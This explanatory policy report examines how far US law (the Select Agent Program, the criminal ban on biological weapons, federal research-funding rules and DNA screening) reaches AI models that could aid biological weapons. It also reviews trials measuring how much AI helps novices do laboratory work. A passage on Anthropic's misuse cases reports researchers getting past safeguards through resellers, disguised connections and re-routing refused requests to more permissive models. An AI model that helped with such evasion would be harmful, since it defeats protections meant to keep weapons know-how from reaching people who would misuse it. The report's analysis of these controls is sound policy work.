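# How far United States national security law reaches AI-enabled biological weapons

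## What would count as a federal mandate over AI-enabled biological weapons?

A federal mandate would be a binding rule that requires developers to test or safeguard an artificial intelligence (AI) model before release because of what it can do in biology, and that lets a named agency punish those who do not. A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin that someone makes or obtains to cause disease or death, and policymakers in the United States worry that AI could make such weapons easier to build. The federal government licenses laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, attaches conditions to research money, controls exports, keeps nuclear weapons information secret and can call on emergency powers. Congress designed none of these powers to make an AI company check whether its product helps with a biological weapon.

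### Chatbots and biological design tools

Two worries drive the debate, each about a different kind of software. The more familiar one is that large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could give a novice uplift, meaning ability beyond what the same person could get from other sources such as search engines and textbooks. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a think-tank paper, describes the danger as lower informational barriers to an attack. In July 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began treating one of its products as highly capable in biology under its own risk framework, though it called the step precautionary.

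The other worry is biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences to predict or design biological molecules. They are most useful to people who already know biology. A prominent example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia announced in February 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers have used the Evo models to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Nobody has yet published an experimentally confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish. A new sequence is a long way from a dangerous organism, which would also have to replicate well in people and spread between them.

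A handful of companies make the leading chatbots, whereas academic groups make many of the biological design tools and give them away. Chan and colleagues cite analysts who counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. These analysts examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Openness matters because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. A company that keeps the weights private can monitor users, refuse requests and close accounts. The publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives up those controls. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, notes that some safeguards work only while the developer keeps complete control. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers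 retrained the model on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity. A rule that applies only after release therefore comes too late for an open-weight model.

### From idea to weapon

Batalis, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the path to biological harm into a planning phase and a physical phase. This simplified order is enough to show where federal law applies, although real projects return to earlier steps.

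| Step | What it involves | Federal powers that attach |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Learning the science, the methods and where to buy supplies | Export controls on some technology |
| Design | Choosing a pathogen or toxin, or altering one | Export controls on some software and technology; conditions on some federally funded research |
| Material | Obtaining samples, DNA and equipment | The Select Agent Program; export controls; conditions on purchases with federal research money |
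| Laboratory work | Growing, testing and producing the agent | The Select Agent Program; conditions on federally funded research |
| Release | Spreading the agent | Criminal law and public health response |

Nuclear secrecy law also governs knowledge and design, but only for nuclear weapons and nuclear material. Emergency and industrial powers are not tied to a single step, because a president directs them at companies. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included reporting requirements for certain models.

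Federal power is greatest over the physical steps, where there are materials and buildings to inspect, while AI helps mostly with knowledge and design. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI does provide uplift, but far more on digital tasks than on physical ones. This mismatch may be reasonable, because a would-be attacker still has to do the laboratory work. Batalis argues that controls at that stage catch threats whether or not AI is involved, while regulating models would prevent only certain kinds of harm. She adds that much of what a chatbot can offer is already available in papers, online protocols and videos. The argument weakens as models get better at coaching people through physical work, so laboratory trials of uplift matter greatly to the legal question.

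### Whom each kind of rule binds

Four legal instruments recur in this field, and people often speak of them as if they were interchangeable.

A statute passed by Congress binds everyone it covers. A regulation binds private parties in the same way, as long as the agency issues it within the authority a statute gives it. The Federal Select Agent Program rests on both a statute and regulations. It requires anyone in the United States who holds a pathogen or toxin on the federal list to register, regardless of who funds the work.

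An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can bind a private company only through a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and the next president can revoke it. A funding condition binds only those who accept federal money. The 2023 order, for example, steered federal research money towards suppliers of synthetic DNA that attested to screening their orders. It did not require suppliers to screen, and a laboratory with private funding could buy from one that had not attested to screening.

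Batalis found in December 2024 that, of the federal mechanisms she reviewed for overseeing biological research, only the Select Agent Program applied to work without federal funding. The White House has since replaced several of those policies, but oversight still falls mainly on federally funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies no overarching biosafety or biosecurity law with enforceable penalties other than the Select Agent Program.

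### Five tests for a mandate

A federal rule amounts to a mandate if it passes all of these tests:

1. It covers the AI model itself, and not only pathogens, DNA, equipment or laboratories.
2. It binds private developers inside the United States, including those that take no federal money and export nothing.
3. A model's biological capability triggers it, as opposed to the computing power used in training or the nationality of a customer.
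4. It requires the developer to test or safeguard the model before release.
5. A named federal agency can enforce it with penalties.

The Select Agent Program binds private parties in the United States and carries penalties, but it would not count as a mandate over AI-enabled biological weapons because it applies to organisms and toxins. A developer does not come under it merely by publishing a capable model. A company's own safety policy may cover the model, set requirements based on its biological capability and apply before release, but it binds only that company, which can rewrite it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a proposal in June 2026 that comes closer to a mandate. It would require developers of the most advanced models to test them for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, reduce those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency.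 Developers have no such duty until a legislature enacts it.

The five points are worth assessing separately because a gap at any one of them could allow a developer to release a dangerous model lawfully. Requiring all five is arguably too high a bar, since several partial rules might together achieve much of what a single mandate would.

The capability trigger is the hardest to write because it requires measuring how much a model adds to a person's ability. Batalis observed that, as of October 2024, no standard evaluation defined what counts as a biological risk.

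### What the trials have measured

The early studies were paper exercises that found little benefit from AI. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain over internet access, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. Test scores later rose, and on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, the leading model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account by one of the researchers who investigated whether a novice could use such answers to carry out laboratory work successfully.

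*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (automated filters for dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The tasks modelled the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and the core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

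Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed that core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

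The headline figures do not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people finished in either group that a true doubling of the odds of success would have reached statistical significance only about a third of the time. The trial also differed from real conditions in ways that made success both easier and harder. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials and split the workflow into separate tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for someone starting alone. But the participants were beginners at using AI as well as at biology, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. According to a later analysis, which Chan and colleagues summarise, researchers have overstated the barrier of hands-on skill.

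The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one benchmark for how large an effect would be alarming. Its forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only informed opinion, but the top of the trial's interval is about half that uplift.

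Newer studies still do not show whether AI's help with biology tasks on a computer carries over to the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues report that the AI group was 4.16 times as accurate. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither gave novices material uplift. The trial barely supports that conclusion, because every participant used a model, leaving no unaided group for comparison, and the sample was small, with one significant outlier. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and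 Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Meanwhile, the companies decide what to release under their own rules. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and focuses on well-resourced teams.

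In the June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated its technology as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusions for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, it again found that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, according to an outside review by MCNAIR.

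Whether a threshold covers a model can depend on how it is worded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas. It may be one, but a company that says its model without safeguards can significantly uplift capable attackers would have had more trouble explaining why the older wording did not apply. Under a mandate, a legislature or an agency would decide whether to make such a change.

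Anthropic also chooses what happens once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic explains that when the classifiers on Fable 5 detect a restricted biology task, the system passes the request to the less capable Opus 5. For scientists who need a more capable model, *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a programme, developed by Anthropic in partnership with the US government, that gives access to Mythos 5.1's biology capabilities. The government is cooperating in that programme, and rival developers need not offer anything similar.

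Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how the company's safeguards performed in five cases where researchers used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. Most involved people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, who reached the models through resellers or disguised connections. One reseller platform served dozens of life scientists and sent the requests that Claude refused to other companies' more permissive models. In another case, Anthropic's classifiers limited a researcher planning bird flu experiments to its weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mostly clerical. Two cases involving toxins largely passed the classifiers because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

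The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. A 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are therefore much stronger evidence of evasion than of weapons work. They also show that voluntary safeguards are limited, because one developer's refusal achieves little if another model will answer. A domestic mandate would reduce this problem among American companies, but it would not reach a foreign developer's open-weight model already in circulation.

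Federal law currently leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the companies. The White House issued new policies on high-risk biological research in July 2026 and on DNA orders in November, but the research policy generally does not cover purely computational work, and the DNA policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of 16 November 2026, Congress had enacted no legislation giving any federal body broad regulatory authority over the development and use of AI, in biology or in general.

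## What does the Federal Select Agent Program control, and where does it stop?

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may hold, use or transfer select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. It is a licensing system for physical material. Knowingly keeping a listed virus without a registration is a crime, but the program places no duty on someone who publishes software that explains how to make that virus.

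### Origins

The Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page traces the program to a microbiologist who lied in 1995 about the reasons for buying three vials of the plague bacterium and was convicted of mail and wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and register the laboratories that transferred them.

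Anthrax letters killed five people in 2001. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act that year, which set out who may not have access to select agents. In 2002 it passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which extended federal control beyond transfers to possession and use. The 2002 act gave everyone who held a listed agent 90 days to notify HHS.

The program's main legal basis is section 262a of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (2002). It requires the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) to keep a list of each biological agent and toxin that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. A companion law, the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002, is the basis for the Department of Agriculture's rules on threats to animals and plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention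 (CDC), part of HHS, runs the program jointly with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service. Both agencies regulate some agents, including the anthrax bacterium.

### From listing to penalties

The program's controls apply to a list of agents. When deciding whether to add an agent, the HHS secretary must consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, whether treatments and vaccines exist and work, and any other relevant criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups. The two departments review the list at least every two years, and it now has 63 entries. A subset called Tier 1, which includes smallpox and Ebola, is subject to stricter security rules because those agents pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse causing mass casualties or severe disruption.

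*Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) criticises the criteria as historically vague and notes that the government has published no clear steps for taking an agent off the list. Agents have still been removed. The three agents most often registered with CDC in 2024 were species of *Brucella*, a genus of bacteria that infects livestock and people, and none is on the current list.

Anyone who wants to work with a listed agent must first register. The rules for human pathogens are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), which HHS has amended many times. A registration covers one physical location, named agents and stated activities, and lasts at most three years. The laboratory must appoint a responsible official and write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. For Tier 1 agents it also needs at least three physical barriers, and either a security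 response within 15 minutes or barriers strong enough to hold an intruder until help arrives. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 lists 230 registered institutions, 36% of them academic and 17% commercial.

Each person with access to an agent needs individual approval, which depends on an electronic records check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Under the regulation, access includes the ability to gain possession of an agent as well as handling it. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI's checks that year identified 18 applicants whom the law bars from access, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.

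Inspectors may arrive unannounced and copy any relevant records. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025. A laboratory needs approval before it sends an agent elsewhere, and the recipient must already be registered for that agent. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024.

Three kinds of experiment need separate approval from the HHS secretary: giving a select agent resistance to a drug when this could make disease harder to control, building DNA that carries the genes for the most lethal listed toxins, and combining the virus that causes COVID-19 with genes that make the original SARS virus harmful. Possessing the products of these experiments also needs approval.

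If a laboratory breaks the rules, the programme can suspend or revoke its registration, refer it for civil fines or notify the FBI. It made little use of these powers in 2024, when it suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one institution to investigators who can pursue fines and passed 14 matters to the FBI. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the programme as a model for AI regulation, reports that it had suspended or revoked about ten registrations by 2016, when roughly 300 institutions were registered.

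The program reports no confirmed theft from a registered institution since 2003, no deaths among laboratory workers, and no reported illness among the public from regulated work. In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses and 273 releases (including workers' accidental exposures), none of which made anyone ill. This is a good record, but it covers only registered institutions, and inspectors have no routine way of finding people who never apply.

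### The same virus in four forms

The regulation forbids anyone to "possess, use, or transfer" a select agent or toxin without a registration, unless an exemption applies. Its definitions cover physical material, including microorganisms and their components, toxic substances, and nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), which it describes as molecules. Exempt material includes dead agents, small quantities of certain toxins, and samples that a clinical laboratory identifies and then promptly destroys or transfers.

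The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids* explains that DNA or RNA counts as a select agent if it can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. For toxins, the rule covers synthetic or recombinant DNA or RNA that encodes the toxic form, if a cell or laboratory system could use it to make the toxin. A laboratory that builds a regulated sequence from scratch needs the same registration as one that extracts it from a natural sample.

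Suppose that a particular virus is on the list. The table shows how the programme treats it in four forms.

| Form | Does the programme apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A vial of live virus | Yes | The virus is a listed agent. |
| A fragment of its DNA or RNA | Only sometimes | The fragment counts if it can produce infectious virus, and otherwise does not. |
| A computer file of its genome | No | The file is data, and no listed material exists. |
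| An AI model's answer on how to make it | No | Advice is not an agent, a toxin or a nucleic acid. |

A person could therefore keep the file and the model's answer without coming under the program, but would need to register before making a molecule that could produce the virus. Turning a file into a molecule often involves a company that makes DNA to order, and separate federal policies deal with screening those orders.

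The regulation's one control on information is that a registered laboratory's security plan must limit staff access to files about select agents to what each person's job requires. This duty comes with registration, so it does not apply to someone who downloads the same file from a public database. Nor does it apply to an AI developer who trains a model on published papers about a listed virus, since the developer can do so without holding anything that requires registration.

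Congress would have to change the law before HHS could close this gap by putting an AI model on the list. The statute lets the secretary list biological agents and toxins, and on any ordinary reading a model is neither.

### Why a list fits new designs badly

AI-designed organisms raise a different problem. A new organism is physical and could in principle go on the select agent list, but somebody must first know about it and judge it dangerous.

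The select agent list also covers genetically modified versions of listed agents, so a researcher who uses a biological design tool to alter a listed virus still needs a registration to make the altered virus. Some entries describe features instead of giving names. For example, the entry for one family of toxins specifies a pattern of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and allows for variation at several positions.

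But each of these entries depends on a hazard that officials already understood. The regulation sets no threshold of similarity below which a heavily redesigned virus no longer counts as the listed one, and design tools could make it harder to tell whether a virus is still covered. An unlisted virus may remain outside the list even after someone makes it more dangerous. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not itself a select agent. HHS added certain hybrids of it and the original SARS virus in November 2021, but that entry does not cover every change that might make the virus spread more easily. None of the three restricted experiments is defined by increased transmissibility either.

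Anderson-Samways and Acharya regard the programme's reliance on a list of known pathogens as its main weakness, because they argue that the gravest biological risks come from engineered pathogens that do not yet exist. In *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body created by Congress, similarly judges that lists are most suitable where researchers already know how concerned to be about an organism or experiment. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls the wider pattern a "streetlight effect", in which each federal mechanism deals only with the dangers its existing tools can address.

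How much the weakness matters depends on the attacker. A novice with a chatbot is more likely to attempt a known pathogen, and the list works fairly well against that because the program regulates the dangerous material wherever the instructions came from. The list works less well against a skilled team using design tools to make something new, although nobody has yet publicly shown this to work for a human pathogen.

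### Proposed repairs

*Identifying and Closing Gaps in the Federal Select Agent Program*, a RAND report by Williams, Popescu and Berke (2025), links the programme's gaps to emerging biotechnologies and suggests ways to mitigate those gaps. Anderson-Samways and Acharya favour a system closer to Canada's, which strictly regulates a list of known pathogens but also requires a licence for potentially dangerous research on newly engineered ones. Licence applicants must assess the risks of their work and plan how to control them.

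Canada's approach relies on judgement. Experts can disagree sharply about how dangerous a pathogen would be before anyone has made it, so a regulator may struggle to apply the rule consistently. A list is clearer, and an inspector needs less expertise to enforce it. Reformers have proposed making the American programme more sensitive to risk in each case, but the government has not adopted those proposals, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not establish why.

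Extending the list could also hold back research on the agents added to it. Wells and colleagues argue that select agent rules discourage laboratories from studying the organisms for which the country most needs vaccines and treatments, leaving fewer experts to call on in an outbreak. They propose using the list to set research priorities, with published thresholds at which an agent would become a candidate for removal. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found limited and mixed evidence that regulation has hindered biodefence. The number of registered institutions has generally fallen since 2015, which is consistent with Wells and colleagues' argument but does not prove it, since the three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed to work with select agents.

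Any of these changes would do more to control organisms than to control AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) offers Congress broader options, including oversight of some privately funded research, an assessment of how AI may affect biosecurity, and a single framework to replace the current mix of rules. A wider biosecurity law could cover more laboratories without covering AI model developers, unless Congress included them.

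### The programme as a model for regulating AI

Anderson-Samways and Acharya nevertheless see the programme as a good precedent for licensing the development of the most dangerous AI systems, because it requires permission at the research stage, before any product is in use, and only for high-risk work. They also conclude that federal inspectors can competently oversee difficult technical work, although they warn that the government has struggled to hire AI specialists.

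Their main reservation is that a checklist is less suited to hazards that regulators don't understand, so they recommend combining one with individual risk assessments. Because those assessments may also be unreliable, they suggest that governments might also need to slow or pause AI development, or invest in safety, until better methods exist.

The study's evidence for the programme's success is modest. It consists largely of the suspensions and revocations, about ten experiments the programme had prevented by late 2021, published expert opinion, and interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked with the programme as inspectors. These officials knew the system well but were hardly neutral. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also acknowledge that some of their lessons for AI rest on general arguments about regulation and have no direct support in the programme's record.

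The comparison is also limited in practice, because a laboratory can account for its vials and an inspector can check the freezer, but no inspector could keep track of every copy of an open-weight model. The program is therefore a much stronger precedent for licensing a developer before release than for controlling everyone who holds a model afterwards.

### The criminal ban on biological weapons

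Criminal law applies even to people who never register with the program. Section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, whether or not the agent is on the select agent list. It also covers attempting or conspiring to do so, and knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation do so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

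A lesser offence in the same section requires less proof of purpose. It applies to anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by protective work, genuine research or another peaceful purpose. Section 175b separately bars certain people from possessing select agents and makes it a crime to knowingly possess one without the required registration.

These laws do not depend on the select agent list, so a newly designed pathogen can count as a weapon under them. They could reach a user who uses a chatbot while trying to build such a weapon, and a person who knowingly joins the plot. Prosecutors would probably find it very hard to show that an AI developer knowingly helped a particular group make a weapon if the developer knew only that some unidentified customer might one day misuse its model. That could change if the developer learned of a specific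 plot and went on helping.

The offences also depend on what people do and know, so a company does not commit one under section 175 merely by releasing a model without testing its biological abilities. The threat of prosecution may deter some attackers, but the offences do not specify which tests a developer should run, what result would be too dangerous or which safeguards to add.

### Applying the five tests

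| Test for a mandate | Select Agent Program | Criminal weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the AI model itself | No: it covers organisms, toxins and some genetic material | No: it covers people's conduct with agents, toxins and delivery systems |
| Binds private developers without federal money or exports | Yes, but only if they hold listed material | Yes, as it binds everyone |
| Takes effect because of a model's biological capability | No: it depends on the danger of the agent | No: it depends on conduct, knowledge and purpose |
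| Requires testing or safeguards before a model's release | No | No |
| Gives a named agency enforcement powers with penalties | Yes: HHS and the Agriculture Department | Yes: the Justice Department prosecutes |

An AI company could come under the Select Agent Program if it opened a laboratory to test its model's advice on a live listed virus. It would then have to register, obtain FBI checks for its staff and have a security plan. Those duties would apply to the virus and the laboratory but not the model, which the company could still release without the program's approval.

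## What do the rules attached to federal research money require?

The White House rewrote the conditions on federal life sciences money twice in 2026. A July policy changed which experiments the government will fund, and a November policy changed where funding recipients may buy synthetic DNA. Both policies address AI, but neither imposes obligations on a company that builds a model with private capital.

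### Dual-use research policy from 2012 to 2025

Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life sciences research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The federal government adopted its first policy on such research in 2012, soon after a dispute over publishing bird flu experiments. That policy required federal agencies to look for it among the projects they funded, and a 2014 policy set up a review process at universities and other institutions. Both policies covered only projects that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, so even a worrying experiment on any other virus was exempt. The project also had to involve one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent easier to spread.

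Guidance from 2017 added a separate review for work that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Much of the debate about such work concerns gain-of-function research, a term that the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) applies to any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. These changes often happen in nature, and scientists make them for many reasons, so federal policy has focused on research that enhances dangerous pathogens.

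In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen reviews into one policy. Section 6.2.2 addressed in silico research, meaning work done wholly on a computer, but only as voluntary guidance for researchers.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", on 5 May 2025, one day before the merged 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days, until early September, to revise the oversight rules (*Trump executive order halts funding for high risk pathogen research*, 2025).

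Universities had already written plans to meet the 2024 rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, withdrew its notice on carrying out the 2024 policy. By 9 May no other agency had told institutions how it would apply the order. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) approved a replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

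### What the July 2026 policy bans

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) no longer depends on a list of agents. It defines a biological agent as any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can cause disease or other specified harm, including bioengineered and synthetic components. A new virus built from a computer-generated design would therefore count as a biological agent without first being added to a list. For federally funded work, this closes much of the gap in the select agent rules, which can miss novel organisms.

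Research with a biological agent is dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
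- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

It must also be able to cause significant negative consequences for society, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh those consequences against any contribution to vaccines and treatments. Another footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

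The government will not fund research that meets both conditions, in the United States or abroad. It may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could result in one of the seven outcomes, but only after a review finds that the ban does not cover the project. The policy also forbids funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern anywhere outside the United States. Other risky research abroad requires an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to oversee the work.

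The policy bans research that poses a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome and requires a review of research with only the potential for one. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy attaches no number to either phrase. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. It is a single standard, but it is probably no clearer than a list of 15 names, because two competent virologists could place the same proposal in different categories.

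### Who reviews the research, and what a violation costs

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must start the review before applying for federal money by judging whether the work meets either definition and confirming the answer in writing. If the work might meet one, the investigator and an institutional committee with at least five members who know the science carry out an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. A designated official also certifies that the institution's applications are accurate.

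If an agency is considering a potentially dangerous project, the investigator and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must change the experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research. A single government-wide review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency. Its members must cover fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity and law enforcement. The policy calls the body an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside other experts. Members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

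The rules are weakest at the first step, where scientists judge whether their own projects are harmless. If a scientist wrongly decides that one is, it goes through the ordinary process, in which the funding agency checks the decision but the review body may not. The review body may audit up to 25% of the projects judged harmless each year. Investigators must also keep reassessing their work, and if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

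An agency can immediately revoke current funding from an investigator or institution that breaks the rules, and can bar them from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution. Recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term that ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that false certifications could expose institutions to claims under the Act.

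For a university that depends on federal grants, these are severe penalties. They mean little to a company that has never applied for one.

The system is also new. The policy gave the funding agencies until mid-October 2026 to establish the review body and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The suspension of funding under the 2025 order stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

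### How the policy treats AI

The July policy applies in the usual way to any proposal that would physically create or modify a dangerous agent as a result of in silico research. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This exemption expressly covers developing models and software, and using them to design novel biological agents.

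A university team with a federal grant may use a biological design tool to propose changes to a virus and keep the results, as long as no entity of concern is involved. If the team then asks for money to build one of the altered viruses, it must compare the proposal with the seven outcomes, and a worrying design would face review or a ban. The tool's developer has no duty at either stage, even if the tool is an open-weight model.

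The exception for entities of concern does cover software, but it depends on who takes part in the work rather than on what the software can do. Researchers who wrote a modest piece of software with a laboratory in a country of concern could lose their funding, while an entirely American team would keep its funding even if its software were far more capable.

There are good reasons to regulate computational work lightly. A design alone cannot infect anyone, and the Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable. The same methods help researchers find drugs, so a broad ban would stop a lot of useful work. But rules that apply only when someone proposes to make a design will miss anyone who doesn't submit a proposal. Once a grant recipient publishes a capable tool, people who will never apply for federal money can use it too.

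The definition of significant negative consequences includes "an information hazard", meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread. But this applies only to research with a biological agent, so it does not extend the ban to purely computational work.

On AI itself, the policy directs OSTP to convene a group of federal agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. The policy sets no deadline for the group's first meeting, does not require it to publish anything and gives it no power to demand information from developers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to synthesise harmful pathogens. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years and consider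 new technology in each review. Four years is a long interval for AI, though OSTP may act sooner.

### DNA synthesis as a checkpoint

Scientists can turn a digital design into DNA by ordering it from a commercial supplier or, in some laboratories, by making it on site with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. Screening at this step could stop a dangerous order whether the idea came from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook.

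Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes how screening works from inside a company that sells synthetic DNA. The supplier compares each order with sequences linked to pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The supplier has to judge the buyer as well as check the sequence because many legitimate scientists need genes from dangerous organisms.

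For years American suppliers screened nucleic acid orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the practice to government guidance issued in 2010. The industry based its own standards on that guidance and updated them in 2017. The government revised its guidance in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI that year made screening a condition of research funding.

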